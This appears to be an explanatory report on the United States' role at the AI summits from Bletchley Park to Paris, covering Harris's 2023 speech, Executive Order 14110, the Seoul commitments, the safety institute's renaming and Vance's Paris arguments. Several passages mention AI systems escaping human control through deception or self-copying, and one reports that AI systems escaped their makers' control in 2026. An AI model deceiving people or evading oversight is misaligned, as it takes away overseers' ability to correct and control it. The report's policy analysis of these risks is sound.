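# The United States at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Paris

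## What did the United States bring to the first AI summit at Bletchley Park?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss artificial intelligence with technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. The first took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Seoul hosted the next in May 2024, followed by Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit after seeking President Joe Biden's backing on a visit to Washington in June 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

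The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Nations, the OECD and other bodies were already working on the wider social effects of AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, describes Bletchley's focus on extreme risk as a complement to that work. Sunak also wanted a leading role for Britain, whose AI industry had attracted less than a tenth as much investment as the American one the year before.

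On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accept that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They express special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and losing control of systems that do not act as people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, noted in *On the UK Summit* that the text mentions catastrophe but not extinction. The countries also call bias, fairness and privacy critically important.

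None of the summit declarations is legally binding. The Bletchley declaration uses the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". It includes no penalties or inspections, and it allows each country's approach to differ according to its circumstances and laws. Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, judged it a statement of intent with no means of enforcement.

### The speech in London

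Biden stayed away and sent Vice President Kamala Harris, whose main contribution came outside the summit. On the afternoon of 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park, she spoke for fifteen minutes at the US Embassy in London, about 50 miles away. Some 250 guests from business, charities, universities and partner governments heard her, by the count of Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. (A pool reporter follows an official and shares notes with the rest of the press.)

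Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with three sentences on the dangers that concerned her host. She said AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and help someone devise bioweapons that endanger millions of lives. She accepted the usual name for these dangers, "existential threats", agreed that they could end humanity, and called for global action against them.

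Then she put the word "existential" to another use. Some threats are already doing harm, she argued, and feel existential to the people they strike. She gave four cases:

- an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition;
- people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made falsehood, which she called existential for democracy.

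From these, Harris concluded that "AI safety", the label Vice President JD Vance would dismiss in Paris fifteen months later, had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individual people, communities and institutions. If AI safety means only bioweapons and runaway systems, a few laboratories and security agencies can handle most of it. Harris's definition also covers the use of AI by lenders, landlords, hospitals and police forces, so civil rights groups have as strong a claim to take part as computer scientists do.

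After listing what the administration had done at home, Vice President Kamala Harris offered its domestic policies as a model for the world, arguing that AI built in one country can affect billions of people in others. That premise is sound, but it supports common rules regardless of which country writes them. The case for American rules also rests on most of the leading AI companies being American, and on Washington having just produced rules that other countries could copy.

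Later in the speech, Harris turned to the AI companies, fifteen of which had made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as reporting the vulnerabilities they find in their models. She called these promises "an initial step" because, she said, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and stable democracy. So she asked for legislation, adding that existing laws on privacy and consumer protection already apply to AI firms. She also rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, but she asserted this more than she argued it. The speech contains no example of a rule that protects people without slowing or otherwise burdening the developer.

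### What Harris announced

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) lists the measures that came with the speech. The most lasting was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Commerce Department was setting up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to write guidelines and benchmarks for judging dangerous capabilities and to test models itself, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It would also give regulators technical guidance on matters such as watermarks on AI-made content and discrimination by algorithms, and share information and research with the institute that Sunak had announced for Britain a week earlier.

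The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) emphasizes evaluating the most advanced models, and adds test environments for outside researchers. Neither document mentions any power to compel a company or hold back a product. Other agencies would decide how to act on the institute's advice. Like the speech, the institute's list of tasks covered both catastrophic capabilities and everyday discrimination. In 2025, the second Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

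In a second measure, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, sought comment on draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Where AI affects people's rights or safety, as in policing, immigration or federal benefits, agencies would have to assess its impact, monitor the risks, train the operators, consult the public and offer a way to appeal.

Thirty states also joined a political declaration on military AI that the United States had issued in February 2023. It commits them to norms such as legal review, rigorous testing and respect for the law of war. Most of the thirty are European. China, India, Israel and South Korea all sent delegations to Bletchley but did not join the declaration, so the group that joined was smaller and friendlier than the one Sunak had gathered.

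The last US contribution was private money from ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. They committed more than $200 million for work on AI that serves the public interest, in areas such as workers' rights, transparency and international rules.

### The executive order behind the speech

Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days earlier, on 30 October, and without it Harris would have had far less to offer as a model. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, sets eight principles for federal policy, from safety and fair competition to civil rights and privacy. Under the eighth, the government should lead "key global conversations" on AI and promote safety principles abroad, with competitors as well as allies.

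The order's strongest provision required companies building "dual-use foundation models" to report information to the Commerce Department. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order defines these models as broadly trained, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and able to perform well, or easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

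Such companies had to tell the government what models they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ operations.

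Harris told her audience that AI developers would have to submit their safety tests to the government. The order was narrower, covering only the few developers able to train models at very large scale. Its reporting provisions required those developers to inform the government but did not let it stop a training run or a release.

Nover quoted critics from both sides. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regretted that the order did not prohibit the most harmful uses of AI in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center feared that it would bring scrutiny to modest-sized and open-source companies. That seemed unlikely with such a high threshold, though the Commerce Department could change it. The order's more serious weakness was that a president can direct agencies under existing statutes but cannot make new law, and a successor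 can undo those directions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Harris almost certainly knew of this risk, since she had asked for legislation in the same speech in which she presented the order as a model.

### Harris at Bletchley Park

Harris was the last leader to arrive, reaching the summit at 11:54 a.m. on its second day. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) records that she answered one shouted question, saying she thought the summit would make a difference, and ignored the next, about whether AI would "exterminate us". She stood front and centre in the group photograph. At the first session she sat to Sunak's right while he praised the American initiatives, and she did not speak before the reporters had to leave.

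The only account of Harris's closed-door remarks comes from the White House, and it describes what she planned to say. An official told the press pool that day that she would urge her fellow leaders in the first session to consider the full spectrum of risks, and in the second would tell company heads to put people's wellbeing and democratic stability before profit. No transcript exists to confirm that she did. Between the sessions she spent about 20 minutes with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, discussing Gaza, Ukraine and Haiti. Gaza also took up much of her exchange with reporters afterwards.

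The second day's main result was a plan for testing AI models. According to the Chair's Summary, participating countries committed to develop state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to let independent testers examine their next models. Harris told reporters that she and Sunak had discussed how their countries' institutes would work together.

### Support for Sunak, or a bid for the lead

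Washington's timing annoyed some people in Britain. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum"* (2023) quoted Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, who complained that the timing undermined the summit's core focus. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy on the opening day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit".

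Officials on both sides denied any quarrel. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months earlier and had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (Harris, 2023), Sunak calls Harris's speech "incredibly significant". The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) lists bias and disinformation among the frontier risks the two discussed, so Downing Street had adopted some of her terms by that evening.

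These denials would carry little weight on their own, since hosts and allies are polite in public. But the White House made its bid to lead openly, so the evidence for it does not depend on British complaints. The White House wrote in its background note for the speech, which Bilbassy-Charters passed on to the press, that Harris was going to London to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Her aides told Politico's Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt, whose article appears in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), that she wanted the American approach to be the blueprint for every country, including Britain. Officials also said she had been pressing colleagues for a timetable since June so that she would have a finished order to show. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that "we will compete as nations".

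The two readings are more compatible than the newspapers suggested. The United States endorsed Sunak's declaration alongside China, sent its vice president and its commerce secretary, and founded an institute that could work with his. This was real support, and the summit would have been worth much less without the country where most frontier developers have their headquarters. But Washington would not accept Britain's definition of the subject or its claim to lead on it.

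### Did the speech dilute the focus on extreme risk?

The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) mocked Harris's speech as fourteen minutes of waffle in which a politician comfortable with civil rights talked about civil rights, when the issue might be a technology that kills everyone. It added that people lose their insurance, go to prison wrongly and fall for disinformation without AI. That second point is weak because bioweapons and cyberattacks also predate modern AI, and in every one of these cases what matters is whether AI makes the harm worse or more common. The complaint about emphasis is harder to dismiss. After her three sentences on extreme threats, Harris mentioned danger to humanity only once more, in her definition.

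Many civil society groups wanted the wider message that Vice President Kamala Harris gave in her speech. Most of the groups in London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley Park and met at the British Library instead, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Many of them feared that talk of future catastrophe was crowding out discussion of bias and discrimination. CSIS considers Harris's speech a diplomatic version of their criticism.

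The next day, Harris told reporters that existential threats should be defined "not only by what they may be but who they may harm" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*). This definition fails as a way of ranking dangers because it uses "existential" for two different kinds of harm. Losing health cover may be existential for one man, but a court can restore it and a legislature can protect the next patient, whereas nobody would be left to repair anything after an extinction. Her practical conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, though. According to the White House note, she said that governments "can and must address both categories of harm", and the executive order tried to. The focus on extreme risks was diluted much more in the rhetoric than in the policy, since the only new measure she described in London that placed a legal duty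 on AI developers was the reporting rule, which Biden had aimed at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, had the opposite complaint. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he objected that Harris had spoken of a threat to humanity's existence without Sunak's caveats, and that Washington had legitimised a speculative fear by endorsing the declaration. The second objection goes too far, since the word "existential" does not appear in the declaration. Castro would have preferred the United States to use the summit to win international recognition for its new safety institute and to persuade other countries to adopt American standards for testing AI.

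## What did the United States agree to in Seoul, and what became of it?

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that attendance and press coverage were lower than at Bletchley. It also says there is some merit in the complaint that the hosts diluted the series by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety as themes.

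The two-day Seoul summit produced four documents. The US government agreed to only three of them, though people often refer to all four together as "the Seoul commitments".

| Document | Date | Who agreed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annexed to the declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Build a network for the science of AI safety |
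| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Work towards proposals on when a model's risks become severe |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Set limits on severe risk and publish a safety framework |

### What the government signed

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published their declaration with the other two government texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the declaration, the countries support one another's efforts to create safety institutes but only "note" the companies' commitments. The annexed statement of intent is more practical: its signatories might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and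 exchange test data, and they state a "shared ambition" to form an international network. In CSIS's view, Bletchley established the idea of a national safety institute and Seoul turned it into a cooperative effort, with Japan, South Korea and Canada all announcing institutes.

The ministers' group was much broader and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and was invited to the ministers' day, but it is not among the signatories.

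The ministers were more specific about danger than the leaders had been. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", echoing the phrase Harris had used in London six months earlier. And they acknowledged that governments had a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, which applied above all to the United States.

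In the ministerial statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on identifying risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This is weaker than the UK government's description of countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The Paris declaration of February 2025 contains no such thresholds, which left the companies to set their own.

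### What the companies promised

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Four more companies joined later, including the American firms Magic and Nvidia, so eleven of the twenty signatories are American.

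AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, sets out eight numbered commitments. The core of them works like this:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples.
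3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
4. It lays down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It publishes all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

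Suppose a company fears that a future model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Under the commitments, the company would say in advance that this ability is intolerable without safeguards, test for it, and then either block the dangerous use or shelve the model. The scheme is valuable because the company sets the limit before it knows whether its next product will exceed it.

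The weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own risk threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. The commitments encourage companies to take advice from their "home governments" and outside testers, but give none of them a veto. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons.

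### Who kept the promise

The deadline fell on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the sixteen original signatories, found that ten had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the Midas Project's tracker as showing six companies complying fully, four partly and six falling short.

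Judged only by whether a document exists, the American record is fairly good. Seven of the nine original American signatories had published something by the deadline, though xAI's document was only a draft. IBM and Inflection missed it and still had no framework by late 2025. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not written a framework for severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. On that list, nine of the eleven American companies had a framework, against three of the nine others. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in November 2025, likewise counts eight of the twenty signatories that had not published as promised.

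The documents' content is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. But a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

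Their most damaging finding concerns thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. The commitments require that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but such vague wording often makes this impossible.

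In 2026 the promise to stop also weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share that concern. This is a reason to discount the institute's grades, which run from B- for Anthropic's framework to D for xAI's, but anyone can check the changes it reports against the published policies.

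The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what competitors do. There is a serious argument for making a pause conditional on competitors, because if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model still gets built, and by people who care less. But the commitments were meant to ease this problem by having the rivals promise the same thing on the same day. Stelling and colleagues add that if companies measure their risks against one another's, standards can slip across the whole industry without any single firm appearing reckless. A company could reply that the commitments allow approaches to evolve, but this defence holds only if it explains the change in public. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier frameworks without a clear justification.

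By July 2026, Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute. The frameworks promised in Seoul have also acquired some legal force, though from California and the EU rather than the US federal government, whose officials were at the summit. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling's group considers it unclear what would count as a violation. Companies can also use a framework to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

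### Raimondo's plan for the institute and the network

The government's own main contribution at Seoul was a strategic vision for the US AISI, the testing institute Harris had announced in London. Commerce Secretary Raimondo released the vision as the summit opened. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives its two premises, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance the science, spread good practice, and support organisations working on AI safety. It would also do technical research, alongside the testing and guidelines already planned. The field then had no standard measures for frontier models.

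Raimondo argued that "safety fosters innovation". That is plausible where customers are reluctant to use a technology they don't trust, but it doesn't necessarily hold for a company when a failed safety test would delay its release. It is more telling that her announcement does not mention discrimination or the other everyday harms on which Harris had built her speech. Under Biden, the institute's public message was already narrowing towards testing advanced models.

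She also announced that the United States would help launch the network described in the statement of intent and host its first meeting near San Francisco, where the institute had opened an office to recruit staff. The institute already had partnerships with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the EU's AI Office. Raimondo wanted "the rules of the road on AI" to come from societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust.

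The network met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Commerce Department named ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the chair. Kenya was included although it had not signed the statement of intent, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, took part only through the EU.

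Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent answers when questioned about a text. They wanted to learn how to make different institutes' tests comparable. The test did not cover weapons or loss of control, so it was practice for the work the ministers had described in Seoul. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-made content, such as deepfakes. The American contribution of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

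### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute continued after Biden's executive order was revoked, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Days before the Paris summit, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Vice President Vance's delegation would not include the institute's staff. They were the technical experts who did the work of the network, which the United States chaired.

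In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But much of its technical work continued. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, write guidelines, and test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

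Lutnick also gave CAISI the new tasks of assessing rival countries' AI systems for security flaws and hostile influence, and defending American companies against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. Its mandate no longer included discrimination or AI-made content, both of which were on the institute's original task list. Lutnick's examples of risk also omitted loss of human control, which the United States had recognised as a potential severe risk in Seoul thirteen months earlier.

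The network changed in a similar way in December 2025, when its members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, but Britain took over as coordinator.

CAISI's own position then became less secure. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for the departure. In November 2026 the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was also CAISI's acting director.

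By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

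The center has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or buried for political reasons. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Both could prove right, but without published reports outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has softened a result. The lack of published reports also undercuts one of Raimondo's three goals, spreading good safety practice.

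The Commerce Department has meanwhile shown that it can act forcefully without the center. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, through an export-control directive citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Neither the 2023 institute nor its successors had this power.

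But President Trump has returned to voluntary promises for the industry as a whole. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

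## What did Vance argue in Paris, and do the arguments hold?

Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. The trip was his first abroad as vice president, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the summit.

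By then President Trump had withdrawn much of what Harris had offered in London as a model. On 23 January, three days after revoking Biden's executive order, he signed a short one of his own, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It makes American "dominance" in AI the goal of federal policy, in a passage that the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces. It also required the budget office to revise the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, which Harris had announced in draft. The order gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and they had not yet written it when Vance spoke.

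### The speech

Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a full transcript, runs to fifteen and a half minutes, about the length of Harris's speech. Vance said at the start that his subject was not AI safety, which he described as the title of an earlier summit, but "AI opportunity". He made four points:

- American AI will remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States will be the partner other countries choose.
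- "Excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it takes off.
- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody may turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- The administration will keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

Two passages suggest that Vance was not simply rejecting rules, as the speech is usually read. He said that trust between countries requires "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. Near the end he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters". But he did not describe a regime he would accept, or name a danger from AI systems themselves that still deserved attention. The threats he dwelt on all came from people who censor, spy or steal.

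His closing story rests on the same assumption. The day before, his hosts had let him hold a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison is a fair account of misuse, but it leaves out loss of control, because a sabre doesn't act without its owner. In Seoul nine months earlier, the United States had recognised loss of control as a possible severe risk.

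### Power plants, chips and rivals

Vance compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and argued that a comparable revolution will not come if regulation deters people from taking risks. He credited the American lead to "an open regulatory environment" and expected the United States to attract over half of the world's roughly $700 billion of AI investment in 2028. Light regulation probably did help, but Vance did not try to separate its effect from the effects of American capital markets, universities and a huge home market.

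Vance's line that drew most attention was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building reliable power plants and factories that can make advanced chips, and he criticised America's friends for deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids. He was right that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and right to worry about chips, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the leading ones, including those that American firms designed. But these are not arguments against safety rules, because a country can build power stations and test its models at the same time.

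He then warned against buying technology from authoritarian states. They sell cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, he argued, and the buyer ends up chained to "an authoritarian master" that gets inside its information infrastructure. He didn't name China, but most listeners would have understood the reference. Vance promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. This requires export controls, which are among the most intrusive regulations any government applies to the industry, so Vance was not objecting to all state control. The administration has not applied the principle consistently either. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China.

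Vance's point about bias contains a similar tension. He recalled image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Google had paused its Gemini model's pictures of people in February 2024 after errors like these. They were real failures, and Vance was entitled to mock them. But he also promised that the administration would "ensure" that American AI systems are free from ideological bias, and a government can't do that without deciding what counts as bias. An order that Trump signed in July 2025 limits the problem by applying only to models that federal agencies buy.

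### Do rules crush small companies?

Vance named two European laws, and neither is mainly about AI. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect six months earlier.

Vance objected that the Digital Services Act polices "so-called misinformation" and stops adults from reading opinions that a government dislikes. The act does not outlaw misinformation, but it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, and regulators can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This gives a cautious company a reason to remove lawful posts, so Vance's worry about the act's incentives is reasonable, even though he described its text badly.

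On the GDPR he made a claim that can be tested. Smaller firms, he said, face endless compliance costs or massive fines, and some simply block European users. The last part is certainly true: the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* both shut out European readers in 2018. Economists have also measured the wider effects:

- Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.
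- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were likelier to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.
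- Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, compared companies in 61 countries according to their exposure to the law. Exposure cut profits by 8% on average and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

Other changes to Google's store may explain part of the fall in the number of apps, and none of these studies measures the value of the privacy people gained. Still, they reach similar conclusions using different data and methods. Vance was right that this law burdened small firms more than large ones.

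The argument is much weaker when extended from the GDPR to AI safety rules. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, even a corner shop with a mailing list, while the safety rules in dispute in the United States apply to a handful of developers. Biden's reporting duty covered only the largest models, and the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A graduate student would fall far below both thresholds. Vance would have had a better case against the AI Act, which also places duties on small firms that sell AI for uses such as hiring. The evidence supports exempting small companies much more than it supports exempting large ones.

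### Do incumbents ask for safety rules?

Vance said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation are very often "the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". As in other industries, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions in sales and a start-up can't, so a strict rule may protect the large company from competition.

The best example Vance had was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. But when legislators wrote bills, most of the big companies fought them. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. After winning amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.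 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was barely a year old, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The milder SB 53 became law in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Altman had already told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws.

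This record contradicts Vance's generalisation. The companies with the most to protect tended to welcome regulation in principle and resist it in practice, and the clearest corporate support came from two challengers. Anthropic, one of the two, has since become a leader, so its position deserves more suspicion now than it did in 2024. Vance's advice to ask whom a safety rule benefits is still good, but answering that question requires reading the rule, because a company acting out of self-interest can still propose a sound one.

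### Does AI supplement workers or replace them?

Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that its most immediate uses almost all supplement people's work. He expected workers to gain higher wages and better benefits. *The Anthropic Economic Index* (2025), published the previous day, found that people worked with Anthropic's Claude models in 57% of conversations, for example by learning from them or refining a draft, and handed over the task in the other 43%. So "almost all" was already an exaggeration. By September 2025, Anthropic found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface handed over the task in 77% of uses.

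Workers can hand tasks to AI without losing their jobs, and the employment figures for 2025 gave Vance more support. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. These findings are reassuring about jobs but less so about Vance's promise of higher wages, since the Danish workers saved about 3% of their time and very little of the gain reached their pay.

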